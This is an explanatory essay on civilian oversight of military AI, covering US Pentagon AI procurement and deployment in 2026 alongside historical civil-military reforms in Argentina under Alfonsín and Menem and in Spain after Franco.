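# Civilian oversight of military AI: how a state can govern what its armed forces buy and deploy

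## What civilian oversight is and how a state acquires military AI

Civilian oversight of the armed forces means that elected officials, civilian ministries, legislatures and courts direct and supervise them. Every democracy practises some version of it, and it now has to cover artificial intelligence (AI). Military AI in 2026 ranges from chatbots that draft memos to software that recommends targets for air strikes and drones that can attack without further orders.

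States need civilian oversight because they arm some of their people to protect the rest, and those people could use the same arms to coerce the rest. The political scientist Peter Feaver (1996), in *The Civil-military Problematique*, asked how a state can have a military strong enough to do anything civilians ask and subordinate enough to do only what they authorise. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, still put this problem at the centre of the field, and wrote of a military that is the proper size as well as obedient. Keeping the army weak reduces the risk of coercion but gives up the protection, so any form of oversight must also be judged by its effect on military strength.

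Voters delegate authority over the armed forces to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military, as *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* sets out. Civilians stay in charge even where officers know more. This holds even if a minister does not understand how a language model works, though the supervision will probably be worse.

Several institutions share the work of civilian oversight. The head of government usually decides whether to use force, and a defence minister runs the department with a staff of civilian officials. The legislature passes the laws and approves the budget, and auditors later check what the money bought. Courts decide whether officials kept within the law. In September 2026, for example, a US appeals court upheld the exclusion of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon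 blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Many of the civilians involved work inside the defence establishment. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) distinguishes the fighting services from a wider "defence sector" of ministries, purchasing directorates and committees. France's Defence Ethics Committee, which has advised the armed forces minister on new technologies since 2020, is part of that wider sector.

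### Four instruments

Under ministerial control, a civilian minister makes the main decisions about money, equipment and plans instead of the generals. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) is an example. In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the civilian deputy to the defence secretary, ordered military leaders to turn the Maven Smart System, an AI platform for targeting and planning, into a formal programme by the end of the fiscal year (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

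Under legal separation of roles, statutes assign different tasks to different institutions. Argentina's National Defence Law of 1988, for example, gave external defence to the armed forces and internal security to the police and border forces.

Limits on money and staff come mostly from the legislature. In the United States, Congress sets policy and permits programmes in one step, called authorisation, and provides the money in another, called appropriation. The annual National Defense Authorization Act belongs to the first step. It gives the Pentagon no budget authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), although historically it has been a fairly reliable guide to what Congress goes on to fund. In September 2026 the Pentagon was asking Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a plan for government-owned data centres secure enough for classified work.

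Procurement is the process of buying a capability, from stating what is needed through contracting, testing and acceptance to later updates. Procurement rules set conditions along the way. The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, for example, calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic operational tests. Persi Paoli and Afina class such rules as soft law. A company that ignores them does not get the contract, even though it may not have broken any statute.

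Civilians can use any of these instruments to speed the armed forces up as well as to hold them back. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, a civilian, told senior leaders and commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive any requirement that is not in statute. So a minister can drop a rule that a predecessor wrote, and a constraint meant to outlast a minister who dislikes it has to be in legislation.

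### Subjective and objective control

Much of the argument over how civilians should control soldiers goes back to Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Classics of Strategy's *The Soldier and the State* explains that Huntington feared American liberal hostility to the military would stop the country from building the forces it needed against the Soviet Union. He therefore looked for a kind of civilian control that would not weaken the military.

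In Huntington's terms, subjective control increases the power of civilian groups over the armed forces. Civilians define, oversee and monitor what the military does, and do not treat military matters as a separate professional sphere. Objective control makes the armed forces professional, politically neutral and autonomous in military matters. Civilians give officers the means to organise, train and equip for external defence, and in return officers accept political subordination. Huntington preferred objective control and thought that civilian interference in military matters would lead to failure on the battlefield.

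Huntington himself raised the main objection to subjective control, which is that "civilians" are not one group. In *State and Soldier in Latin America*, the political scientist Wendy Hunter quotes the argument that maximising civilian power always means maximising the power of particular civilians. Her example is Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, who had an impressive command of the armed forces and used them as a domestic political tool. The objection also applies, in a milder form, to stable democracies, where a measure that strengthens the defence secretary against the generals may not help Congress and may even weaken it.

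The standard objection to objective control is that professional soldiers have not reliably stayed out of politics. Hunter cites Alfred Stepan's work on the "new professionalism", which shows that the most technologically advanced militaries in Latin America were the ones that took power in the 1960s and 1970s. Eliot Cohen and Feaver object that American practice has never matched Huntington's model in war or in peace, a view the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* endorses. Stepan's point seems more damaging because armies with much of the professionalism that Huntington recommended still seized power, whereas Cohen and Feaver show that a country can keep its army obedient without objective control.

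Hunter still regards objective control as at least a necessary complement to subjective control, but doubted mainly that Latin American governments in the 1990s could put it into practice, because they had few external enemies and their budgets were under pressure. The United States in 2026 has neither problem, but it does have trouble with the boundary the theory relies on. If officers are to be autonomous in "military matters", someone has to decide whether choosing a commercial language model is a military matter.

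### The kinds of military AI in use

Office software is the military AI with the most users. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok. MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists their uses as planning, policy, logistics and administration. By 31 August, 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million personnel had used the portal. It had more than 2 million users in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

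Logistics tools predict what the forces will need. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy, produce and deliver, and the Defense Logistics Agency hopes to use predictive analytics to spot shortages before they become urgent, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. Such tools could also create sensitive information. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes a manager at the technology company Broadcom, who gave the hypothetical case of an AI system with access to maintenance, supply and deployment records. If someone asked it which units would struggle over the next 60 days, it would produce an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained.

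The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with Palantir, Google and other companies, originally to analyze intelligence. Its algorithms searched satellite and drone footage for people and objects of interest. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes how the project later expanded to phone location data, social media, radar and infrared sensors.

A decision-support system goes a step further and recommends targets, plans or priorities to a person who formally decides. The Maven Smart System is the leading American example. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits it with helping the US military to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. AI tools in that war synthesised intelligence, helped to rank targets and built strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).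 Operators are generally supposed to verify a recommended target for themselves, but Toh and Ayoub worry that operators will defer to the software instead. The worry is reasonable at that pace, although the number of strikes alone doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon is paying for drones that can coordinate with one another and keep striking after they lose contact with their operators. The Air Force expects to spend $8.9 billion between 2025 and 2029 on AI-enabled aircraft that will fly alongside crewed squadrons.

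Cyber tools find, exploit or repair weaknesses in computer networks, or automate routine work for the people who do this. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by itself. One that an Army team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The April article in Foreign Policy predicted that militaries would adopt agents for offensive cyber operations over the next few years.

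Some of this technology exists only because armed forces ordered it, such as the Air Force's autonomous aircraft and Maven, which the government owns and Palantir developed. The models on GenAI.mil are commercial products, adapted for government networks and used under agreements with their suppliers. Commercial AI has also moved beyond office work. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, announced in May 2026, cover eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and put their AI capabilities on classified networks "for lawful operational use". One system can combine commercial and purpose-built technology. In a $100 million Pentagon contest for software to direct drone swarms, one successful entrant plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for the drones.

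Stanley says flexible contracts and online marketplaces have also cut the time needed to choose a vendor from months to less than ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Security approval to run a system on military networks can still take up to 18 months, and the Pentagon is reviewing that step.

### Three properties of software

Software can be copied at little cost. Unlike moving a tank to another unit, adding a Maven account takes nothing from existing users. Until October 2026, the Marine Corps' licence allowed only named commands to use Maven, and only over one secret network. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that a single new agreement then opened it to every command, including the reserves. The number of Maven users across the US military rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Running the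 software is harder than copying it. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and James Mazol, a senior research official there, called computing power one of its biggest challenges.

Software also changes after purchase. Suppliers replace the model with newer versions. The January strategy requires the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. Users also apply the software to new tasks. Maven has grown from intelligence into logistics, force readiness and budgeting data, and Harper quotes Stanley on how operational units take a process and "reconstruct" it. A test before acceptance therefore covers one version in one role, and both may have changed a few months later.

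Finally, most of this software is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A model that summarises contracts for a company can summarise intercepted messages for an army. Such overlap also makes spending on military AI hard to measure. Toh and Ayoub could not isolate the AI share of the US defence budget, because AI is a general-purpose technology used across many programmes. The $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomy in 2026 includes remotely operated drones but excludes AI for maintenance forecasts and administration.

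### Three positions

Supporters of restriction-first reform would begin by cutting the armed forces' legal powers, budget, personnel and control over purchases, as President Raúl Alfonsín did in Argentina after 1983. Supporters of redirection would give the armed forces a defined mission that civilians accept, with the resources to carry it out, as Spain did after 1977. Supporters of executive discretion would let the elected executive decide how the armed forces use AI, within the law but without limits set by suppliers.

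## The case for restriction first: Argentina, 1983 to 1989

Raúl Alfonsín took office as president of Argentina on 10 December 1983, after seven years of military dictatorship. The armed forces had been overthrowing elected governments since 1930, often with much civilian support, but few people wanted the last junta back. At least 9,000 citizens "disappeared" under its rule, unemployment reached record levels, and in 1982 it lost a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands (the Malvinas). Alfonsín began cutting the armed forces' powers, budgets and numbers, and took or proposed most of the measures within two years.

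### Why cut first

The case for restriction begins with the powers that officers held in 1983. Ugarte (2019), who later helped to draft the law that removed those powers, describes them in *Génesis, formación y consecuencias de la Ley de Defensa Nacional*. Law 16.970, which an earlier military government had enacted in the 1960s, defined "national security" as a condition in which the nation's vital interests were free from substantial disturbance, and "defence" as everything the state did to achieve it. General Osiris Villegas, one of the thinkers behind the law, counted empty regions and underdeveloped mining among the disturbances, so almost any public policy could become a military matter. The service commanders sat on the National Security Council, which planned long-term policy. Statutes also required military officers to run the border guard, the coast guard, the prison service and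 the intelligence agencies. In practice officers ran the federal police as well, so an elected government could keep order only while the armed forces cooperated.

A government in that position gains little control by giving the military a new mission. Officers can accept the mission and its funding, keep their existing powers, and defy a president who objects. They had also just used these powers against their own citizens, so civilians had little reason to trust a promise of good behaviour. Supporters of restriction conclude that the government must take away the military's means of coercion before it assigns a new mission.

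The case for restriction first also rests on timing. In *As Relações Civis-Militares na Argentina num Período Pós-Transição*, the political scientist David Pion-Berlin (2000) explains that the regime fell apart so fast after the Falklands defeat that officers could not dictate terms to their successors. The new government quickly annulled the amnesty the officers had written for themselves. But the government's advantage was likely to shrink as memories of the war faded, the officer corps regrouped and voters turned to the economy. A careful president would therefore start with the most punitive measures, let them lapse after a while, and then work on making the armed forces more professional. Pion-Berlin leaves open whether Alfonsín reasoned this way.

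Restricting the armed forces is also easier for a ministry than redirecting them. Eissa (2016), in *Otra vuelta de tuerca*, quotes Horacio Jaunarena, one of Alfonsín's defence ministers, who recalled that politicians had long left defence to the officers and that most civilian "experts" were spokesmen for the armed forces. Three defence ministers died within three years. Officials with so little knowledge and continuity can still cut a budget or transfer a power by decree, but they would find it much harder to design a mission that soldiers took seriously.

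Scholars dispute how weak the armed forces were. Eissa cites Ernesto López and Patrice McSherry, who argue that defeat did not leave civilians in a dominant position, because officers controlled the 18-month transition and used it to protect their prerogatives. Alfonsín's party, the Radical Civic Union, also never controlled the Senate. His ministers thought another coup was possible at any time and measured success by whether they would reach the 1989 election. If they were right about the danger, the opportunity for reform was narrower than Pion-Berlin suggests, though that arguably made it more urgent to use it.

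### What Alfonsín changed

Five days before the inauguration, the outgoing junta enacted the first reform, Law 23.023, at the elected government's request. The law abolished the rules reserving the leadership of civilian agencies for officers, transferred the functions of the three service commanders to the president, and placed his military powers in the defence minister's portfolio. The junta's willingness to sign it is perhaps the best evidence that the military was weak at the time.

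The three commanders became chiefs of staff, subordinate to the minister. As Hunter recounts, further laws moved decisions about the military budget, defence production, logistics and national defence policy from the service chiefs to the civilian-led ministry. Controlling both money and policy matters more than controlling either alone, because a service that writes its own budget can quietly ignore a policy it dislikes.

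A 1983 decree then transferred the armed forces' industrial shareholdings to the Ministry of Defence. Over the decades, the services had built up a large industrial complex in arms, metals, petrochemicals and shipping. The head of the navy complained that the government had neither asked for nor listened to the services' views. Jaunarena admitted that the ministry had few officials with the experience to supervise the firms.

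A 1984 decree gave the ministry the power to appoint, transfer and retire senior officers, and the government soon cut their number by almost half. According to Pion-Berlin, the government removed about 50 generals for their closeness to the dictatorship. It promoted others who were loyal or relatively uncompromised. Also in 1984, the ministry took over the border guard from the army and the coast guard from the navy, so the services lost their own police forces.

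Formal power over officers' careers did not always work in practice. Alfonsín wanted Captain Alfredo Astiz, who had become the most visible face of the repression, out of the navy. The navy protected him, and Alfonsín did not get his way. According to Mazzei's *Símbolo por partida doble*, Alfonsín himself considered this a failure.

Alfonsín removed more than 200 active and retired military personnel from the main intelligence agency and made it answer directly to the presidency. Civilians headed the intelligence services for the first time since their creation. This reform probably protected the government more than its size suggests, because a president is vulnerable if he relies on officers for information about plots by officers.

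Argentina made very large cuts to military spending and personnel. By Hunter's figures, military spending fell from $9.2 billion in 1982 to $4.9 billion in 1989, in constant 1993 dollars. The armed forces' share of public-sector spending fell from 32.3 per cent in 1982 to 18.4 per cent in 1990. Part of this decline would have happened under any government, because Argentina fought a war in 1982. The personnel figures avoid this problem because they start in 1983, after the war. Personnel fell from 175,000 that year to 95,000 by 1989, a cut of 46 per cent.

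Eissa reports that defence spending fell from 4.7 to 2.3 per cent of GDP, and Jaunarena described the lower figure as roughly the historical norm. He was presumably excluding the late 1970s, when, according to Hunter, the share was about 8 per cent. The government wanted a weaker military, but with high inflation and a large public debt, it would have looked for savings anyway.

Because of the cuts, buildings and equipment deteriorated, and units lacked the fuel and ammunition to train properly. By the late 1980s the services had shortened the working week, and the barracks and the army ministry were typically empty by two in the afternoon. Officers of all ranks reportedly took second jobs. The army, historically the service most involved in politics, lost the most. Hunter describes soldiering as part-time work, which is a poor basis for the professional pride that Huntington's objective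 control relies on.

### The National Defence Law of 1988

The next president can reverse a decree, and Law 16.970 remained in force until the *Ley de Defensa Nacional* (Law 23.554) repealed it in 1988. Article 2 of the new law limits national defence to conflicts that require the use of the armed forces, or their deterrent effect, against aggression of external origin. Economic trouble and political dissent at home no longer qualify. Article 4 requires anyone deciding a defence question to take into account the "fundamental difference" between national defence and internal security, and leaves internal security to a separate law.

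Other articles apply this separation to institutions. Military intelligence bodies may never make domestic politics a subject of their work. The joint staff and the three service chiefs answer to the defence minister, as do the border guard and the coast guard. The president chairs a new National Defence Council made up mainly of cabinet ministers. Service chiefs attend when the defence minister thinks it necessary, whereas their predecessors sat on the old security council by right. The chairs of the two congressional defence committees may also join. Hunter notes that such a law could not stop officers who were determined to intervene, but it made intervening riskier because they would now have to break the law openly.

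The law's history fits the argument about timing less well than the decrees do. Ugarte, then an adviser to the chairman of the lower house's defence committee, worked on the text throughout. The ministry's first draft did not define defence, and he proposed a definition. The lower house debated the bill for two days in August 1985 and passed it mainly with Radical votes. Some members of the Peronist opposition still wanted the armed forces to have a role against internal unrest. Even a reformist Peronist draft referred to war by "non-conventional means", which in army manuals meant subversion.

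The Senate passed an amended version in October 1986, but the lower house's defence committee, which the Radicals controlled, did not push it forward. Serious bargaining began only after the Radicals lost their absolute majority in that house in September 1987. Ugarte and Luis Tibiletti, a retired captain who advised the reformist Peronists, combined the two sides' proposals, and their text became law with a few changes in April 1988.

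Ugarte blames the four-year delay on the armed forces and their sympathisers in both parties, though his narrative suggests that ordinary party politics also mattered. The central statute of the restriction programme passed only after the first military rebellion and after the government had lost an election. The military's earlier weakness had been enough for decrees and for a law that the junta itself agreed to sign, but the legal separation of roles needed opposition votes, which may be part of why it lasted. The law was still in force in 2024, when, according to El Cronista's *Las Fuerzas Armadas podrán actuar contra amenazas terroristas* (2024), the government repealed an earlier decree on how to apply it.

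### Three rebellions

Junior and middle-ranking army officers rebelled three times between April 1987 and December 1988. Argentines called them *carapintadas*, or "painted faces", after their camouflage paint. Army commanders shared many of the rebels' grievances and quietly resisted orders to put down the first revolts. Alfonsín negotiated after each revolt, which Hunter considers a bad precedent for civilian authority.

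The first trigger was the prosecution of officers for torture, killings and disappearances under the dictatorship. Alfonsín had campaigned on a distinction between those who gave the orders, those who went beyond them and those who merely obeyed. He wanted to try only those near the top. He let the highest military court hear the cases first, hoping the armed forces would purge themselves. The court's members, all retired officers, stalled for months and then declined to prosecute over orders they considered legitimate.

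From there the government lost control of the process, as Eissa shows. Peronist senators had already changed the code of military justice, which allowed many more complaints. A civilian federal court took over the junta case in October 1984 and convicted former commanders in December 1985, but its judgment also ordered the trial of regional commanders and others with operational responsibility. In December 1986 Congress passed a "full stop" law that set a deadline for new charges, but about 300 officers still faced prosecution when the deadline expired. The first rebellion followed in April 1987, and within the year another law absolved officers below the rank of colonel on the ground that they had obeyed orders.

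Even so, the last of the three rebellions came in December 1988, when most junior officers no longer had to fear a trial, so something else was keeping the movement going. Hunter argues that the army's isolation, professional decline and lack of a mission widened the rebels' following. Pion-Berlin adds a quarrel within the army that began before Alfonsín's government. Young veterans had come back from the Falklands furious with commanders who had sent them to fight badly prepared and then covered up the failure. The rebels of 1987 and 1988 mocked the high command as desk officers, a grievance that a larger defence budget would not have settled.

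### Was restriction the mistake?

Hunter argues that Alfonsín restricted the armed forces and excluded them from politics but gave them little else to do, and that this policy produced the defiance it was supposed to prevent. She also cites Pion-Berlin's view that civilian policymakers tend to confuse the military's political power with its professional strength. Officers with political power threaten democracy, but a well-trained and well-equipped army may be more willing to stay out of politics.

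The 1988 law formally gave the armed forces the mission of defending against external attack, but the government had publicly declared that war with any neighbour was no longer likely. It had good reasons, since Argentina had signed a peace treaty with Chile in 1984 and was building closer economic ties with Brazil. Pion-Berlin observes that this declaration and the ban on internal security work left officers with no professional purpose. They also lacked the fuel and ammunition to train for their one remaining task. Hunter's description is right, because officers could not prepare for their mission, so it did not amount to redirection.

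Her causal claim is harder to establish. The prosecutions, the budget cuts, the loss of a mission and the resentment over the Falklands all affected the same officers within a few years, so nobody can isolate the effect of the cuts. The rebels came from the army, which had lost the most money, while the navy defended its accused officers without a comparable revolt. This slightly supports her claim, but the services differed in too many other ways for it to settle much. The next president, Carlos Menem, pardoned the officers and kept most of the restrictions, and the revolts stopped after 1990. This suggests that restriction alone did not cause the revolts, although Menem also gave the armed forces new work abroad.

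Pion-Berlin agrees that Alfonsín relied heavily on penalties and offered the military very few rewards. He thinks each penalty was reasonable by itself, but imposing so many together for so long did the damage. He judges the president's choices less harshly than Hunter does. Voters demanded justice, and refusing to try the junta would probably have cost the Radicals seats in the 1985 elections. The military court's obstruction then dragged out trials that Alfonsín had meant to be short. If this is right, the lesson is more about limiting punishment than about the military's missions. A government that punishes officers should control, as far as judicial independence allows, how long the punishment lasts and how far down the ranks it goes.

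Hunter herself allowed in 1996 that restriction might have been necessary for bringing the armed forces back in on terms that suited civilian rule. The record since then has strengthened that concession. Mani (2015), in *The Argentine Military in Democracy*, describes a sequence of confrontation, incorporation and finally subordination, which produced more far-reaching civilian control than anywhere else in Latin America. Mani credits the restructuring of the forces, legal limits on their roles and an increasingly strong defence ministry, all of which Alfonsín began. *Toward a Citizen Soldier Paradigm* (2017) likewise judges the order of the reforms positive, though not free of obstacles. Pion-Berlin (2022) finds that civilian control in Argentina is now strong and institutionalised.

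These assessments support restriction as a first step but not as the whole policy, because the sequence that worked included a later phase of incorporation. The dictatorship's own failures also contributed. After the repression and the Falklands War, neither officers nor voters had much desire for another coup, and a more lenient president might have had the same advantage.

Establishing civilian control also weakened Argentina's armed forces. Bundy (2017), in *Civilian Control and Military Effectiveness*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, asks why reform undermined the armed forces' effectiveness in Argentina but not in Chile. When President Barack Obama visited in March 2016, Argentina had no working aircraft suitable for escorting his plane, so American fighters had to do it. That was 27 years after Alfonsín left office, and several later governments share the responsibility.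 Bundy finds that both the amount of money and the way governments allocated it mattered, but he could not determine which did more damage because the two changed together.

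## The case for redirection: Argentina after 1989 and Spain after 1977

By the time Carlos Menem succeeded Alfonsín in July 1989, Argentina's officers had lost most of their political powers and the means to do their jobs. Supporters of redirection think it was dangerous to leave officers without the means to work, because an army with nothing to do still has weapons, a chain of command and thousands of ambitious officers who will look for another purpose.

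### Why the mission matters

Armed forces looking for a new role are most likely to find one at home. Hunter lists four kinds of work open to Latin American forces in the 1990s: defending the borders, international peacekeeping, internal security, and "civic action", such as building roads or delivering food and health care. She warns that internal security and civic action tend to grow. Soldiers who fight drug traffickers begin to gather intelligence, and tracking drug shipments is hard to separate from tracking political opponents. In Ecuador, seemingly harmless civic action gave the army an opening to ally itself with right-wing evangelical groups against progressive Catholics and indigenous organisations. Civic action can also stunt civilian agencies, because the army is already doing their work.

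An external mission avoids these problems and gives officers something to lose. A captain who hopes for a foreign posting and modern training risks much more by defying the government than one with a part-time job in an empty barracks.

The case for redirection is strongest when civilian government is weak. Legal restrictions work only while civilians enforce them, and in Latin America civilians had often asked the army to step in. Hunter argues that officers absorbed in professional work would be less inclined to agree to such a request. If she is right, redirection offers some protection in the crises where restriction is likely to fail.

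Hunter considers whether governments could keep military budgets at roughly Cold War levels in exchange for obedience, and concludes that few in the region could afford to. Huntington advised new democracies to take a cheaper course, shrinking their forces and spending the savings on better pay and benefits.

### Menem's bargain

Menem began with a concession. By the end of 1990 he had pardoned the leaders of the revolts against Alfonsín and the officers imprisoned for the repression, including the junta members. Some extremists in the army took this for weakness and launched a fourth revolt in December 1990. Menem ordered the army's commanders to crush it, and loyal troops fired on the rebels. Commanders had quietly resisted similar orders in 1987. Hunter thinks they became willing to act because the later revolts had more to do with politics and ideology than with the professional grievances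 that the commanders shared.

The new mission was UN peacekeeping, which was Menem's own idea. In September 1990 he sent two ships, transport aircraft and about 600 personnel to join the blockade of Iraq. In March 1992 an army battalion of almost 900 went to Croatia, with new troops rotating in every six months. Other troops went to Somalia, Cyprus, Kuwait, Haiti and Angola, and in 1995 Menem opened a training centre for peacekeepers from around the world. Soldiers abroad earned more and trained with better-equipped armies. Argentine troops marched beside Americans in a Gulf War victory parade less than ten years after the Falklands defeat.

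Legislation had little to do with this change. Huser (1998) points out in *Democratic Argentina's "Global Reach"* that the National Defence Law of 1988 did not list peacekeeping among the military's missions. The bargain therefore depended on Menem himself more than the legal restrictions did.

Menem kept cutting the armed forces. Between 1989 and 1993 they shrank from 95,000 to 65,000 people, and military spending fell from 2.6 to 1.7 per cent of gross national product. Posts for army generals dropped from 70 in the 1980s to 32 in 1995. Menem also privatised the main military firms and ended conscription after barely consulting the commanders, who made no public protest. In return, officers got pay rises and some new equipment, paid for partly from the sale of the firms.

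Peacekeeping suited a government with little money because it needed few advanced weapons. Only about 3,000 people, roughly one in twenty of the forces, were serving abroad at any one time in 1994, although rotations meant that many more would eventually take part. In Hunter's work, the historian Robert Potash cautioned that the officers, despite their enthusiasm, had not chosen peacekeeping freely but accepted it because their standing at home had fallen so far.

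### What officers thought

The best evidence that the mission changed attitudes comes from the political scientist J. Samuel Fitch, who surveyed Argentine officers in 1985 and 1992. Hunter reports that support for international peacekeeping as a military mission rose from 3 to 81 per cent, while the share who named internal security as a mission fell from 70 to 30 per cent. Civic action had also lost favour. In 1992 half of retired officers thought it a legitimate mission, but only a quarter of those on active duty did.

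These are very large changes for seven years, and they fit what supporters of redirection would predict, but peacekeeping is probably not the only cause. Argentina had few troops abroad in 1985, so officers then had little reason to think of peacekeeping. The 1988 defence law is another obvious reason why fewer officers named internal security. Fitch found that active officers widely accepted the official position that regular forces should act at home only as a last resort. Many also did not want their soldiers to repress Argentine citizens again. The 30 per cent figure covers only officers on active duty, and the gap between retired and serving officers on civic action suggests that some of the change came from older officers leaving.

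Peacekeeping did not stop the revolts, since the first ships left for the Gulf only three months before the fourth rebellion and most of the missions came later. Menem stopped them with pardons and then with force. Peacekeeping may still explain why no further revolt followed, even though he cut the forces by another third and abolished conscription. Hunter gives other reasons for the calm. Officers knew that most of the elite and the middle class backed Menem, that public complaints about pay hurt the military's image, and that dissent could end a career.

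### Who ran the ministry

Menem kept nearly all the powers that Alfonsín had moved to the defence ministry, but civilians did not always use them. Hunter reports that, according to critics, serving and retired officers still set the agenda on questions such as which weapons programmes to start or end. Civilians lacked the interest, the knowledge or both, so they left these decisions to the officers. Menem set general guidelines for shrinking the forces and let the services work out the details.

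The services then reorganised without a common plan. Salaries took 80 per cent of the budget. Some of the weapons that the services kept or bought were incompatible, and others lacked the staff and parts to keep them working. Hunter suggests that the government may have had to accept this waste to maintain objective control, since a ministry that imposed its own plan might have upset the bargain with the officers.

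That seems too generous to Menem. Officers can have a respected mission and freedom in how they train for it while civilians decide what to buy. Spain's ministry took over the main equipment decisions in the 1980s without provoking a revolt. Argentina's civilians had the legal authority to do the same. A shortage of people who understood the subject explains their passivity at least as well as a deliberate bargain does.

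### The Condor II missile

Menem did intervene directly in one weapons programme. After the Falklands War, the air force began developing the Condor II, a ballistic missile with an estimated range of 600 miles, in partnership with Egypt and Iraq. The missile never flew, but the air force took pride in it and regarded it as a symbol of national sovereignty. Work continued for almost two years after Menem took office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993).

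The Nuclear Threat Initiative's missile chronology (NTI, 2010) shows how hard it was for President Menem to stop the Condor II project. On 6 May 1991 he announced that the missile was "totally deactivated", but the same day his defence ministry said it had not yet decided. Ernesto Crespo, a former air force chief, said that Argentina would become a "banana republic" without the missile, and Menem had the serving chief put Crespo under house arrest for 30 days. That month generals kept American observers out of the missile factory at Falda del Carmen, although Menem had approved the visit.

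Decree 995 of 28 May 1991 took the programme away from the air force. It abolished the old space commission and created CONAE, a civilian agency directly under the president and chaired by the foreign minister. The defence ministry had 30 days to make a full inventory. All parts of the missile were to be dismantled, converted to peaceful purposes or left unused, so that the cancellation would be "complete and irreversible". The scientists, buildings and materials went to CONAE.

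The air force obstructed the inventory into early 1992. That August, the first stages of 14 missiles were still in storage at the factory, and nobody could account for some of the guidance systems. The government shipped engines and airframes to Spain in January 1993 for later destruction, but hard-line officers held back other parts. The government did not obtain two guidance systems, three computers and the launching equipment until September 1993, 28 months after the decree. The Los Angeles Times reported that American officials were still waiting for drawings and computer software at that point. These were the hardest items to verify, because an officer could hand over drawings and keep a copy.

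The technology had also spread to Iraq. In August 1993 UN inspectors found three plants there identical to those at Falda del Carmen, and two rocket motors whose serial numbers matched Argentine production. Argentina joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restricts missile exports, in November 1993.

Menem won, but he had considerable help from abroad. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) attributes the programme's collapse to the withdrawal of Egypt and Iraq and to the decision of France, Italy and West Germany, whose companies had supplied the technology, to join the control regime. *Hacia una política espacial en la Argentina* (Blinder 2015) describes repeated international pressure on Menem's government. Hunter thinks Menem ended the project mainly because he wanted to align Argentina with the West, though she adds that he acted firmly only once he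 had partly settled his conflict with the military.

The decree did redirect the scientists, at least. In 1996 a Russian rocket launched a small Argentine satellite built by 20 engineers, most of whom had worked on the Condor. The air force lost a project it valued and got no comparable mission in its place. It did get 40 American Skyhawk aircraft, a purchase its chief announced in May 1992, but the chronology does not link them to the missile. Supporters of redirection would expect a service that had only lost something to resist, as the air force did. The episode also shows that even when civil-military relations improve generally, a service may not give up a weapon it wants to keep.

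### Spain pays first

Spain's reformers faced a stronger military. General Francisco Franco had ruled since winning the civil war in 1939, and when he died in November 1975 his armed forces were intact, conservative and garrisoned across the country, mainly to control the population. They had not lost a recent war or disgraced themselves as Argentina's juntas later did, so a government that began by confronting them would have taken a much greater risk.

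In *Spanish Case Study*, the political scientist Thomas Bruneau (2000) describes a bargain in which civilians guaranteed the unity of Spain, the restored monarchy and respect for the law, and promised to modernise forces whose equipment and training were badly out of date. In January 1977 the cabinet agreed to raise the defence budget by 31 per cent a year, after a total increase of 20 per cent over 1971 to 1976. The offer was generous, even though high inflation in the late 1970s would have reduced much of the new money's value.

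In July 1977 Spain's government merged the three service ministries into a single Ministry of Defence. The old arrangement had put three military voices in the cabinet, as Narcís Serra recalls in *La política española de defensa* (1986), a lecture he gave at Oxford as defence minister. The new ministry was weak at first. A civilian took charge in 1979, and the ministry had no building of its own until early 1985.

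Hardly any civilians in Spain knew enough about defence to run it. Under Franco it had belonged to the officers, and it was risky for anyone else to show an interest. In the late 1970s a self-appointed group of academics, politicians and officials, mostly from the foreign ministry, began studying defence. They became known as the "Sanhedrin", after the ancient Jewish council. They read academic work, took short courses, went on exchanges and talked to Spanish officers. After 1982 some of them learned on the job at NATO in Belgium. Together with a few sympathetic officers, they worked out most of the new relationship between the government and the armed forces.

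The 1977 reforms also created a board of joint chiefs at the top of the military chain of command. Serra explains that its designers wanted to keep the political and military organisations separate. As a result, the minister's relationship with the chiefs was undefined. A 1980 law made the prime minister responsible for directing a war without giving him clear powers over the armed forces.

### The coup of February 1981

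On 23 February 1981 an armed unit of the Civil Guard, Spain's militarised police, seized the lower house of parliament with the prime minister and cabinet inside. Army units in important regions mobilised in support. The coup failed after King Juan Carlos, the commander-in-chief, publicly opposed it.

By then the promised budget rises were four years old. The money had not secured the loyalty of the plotters or the units that supported them. It may have kept others in their barracks, but Bruneau credits the king with that.

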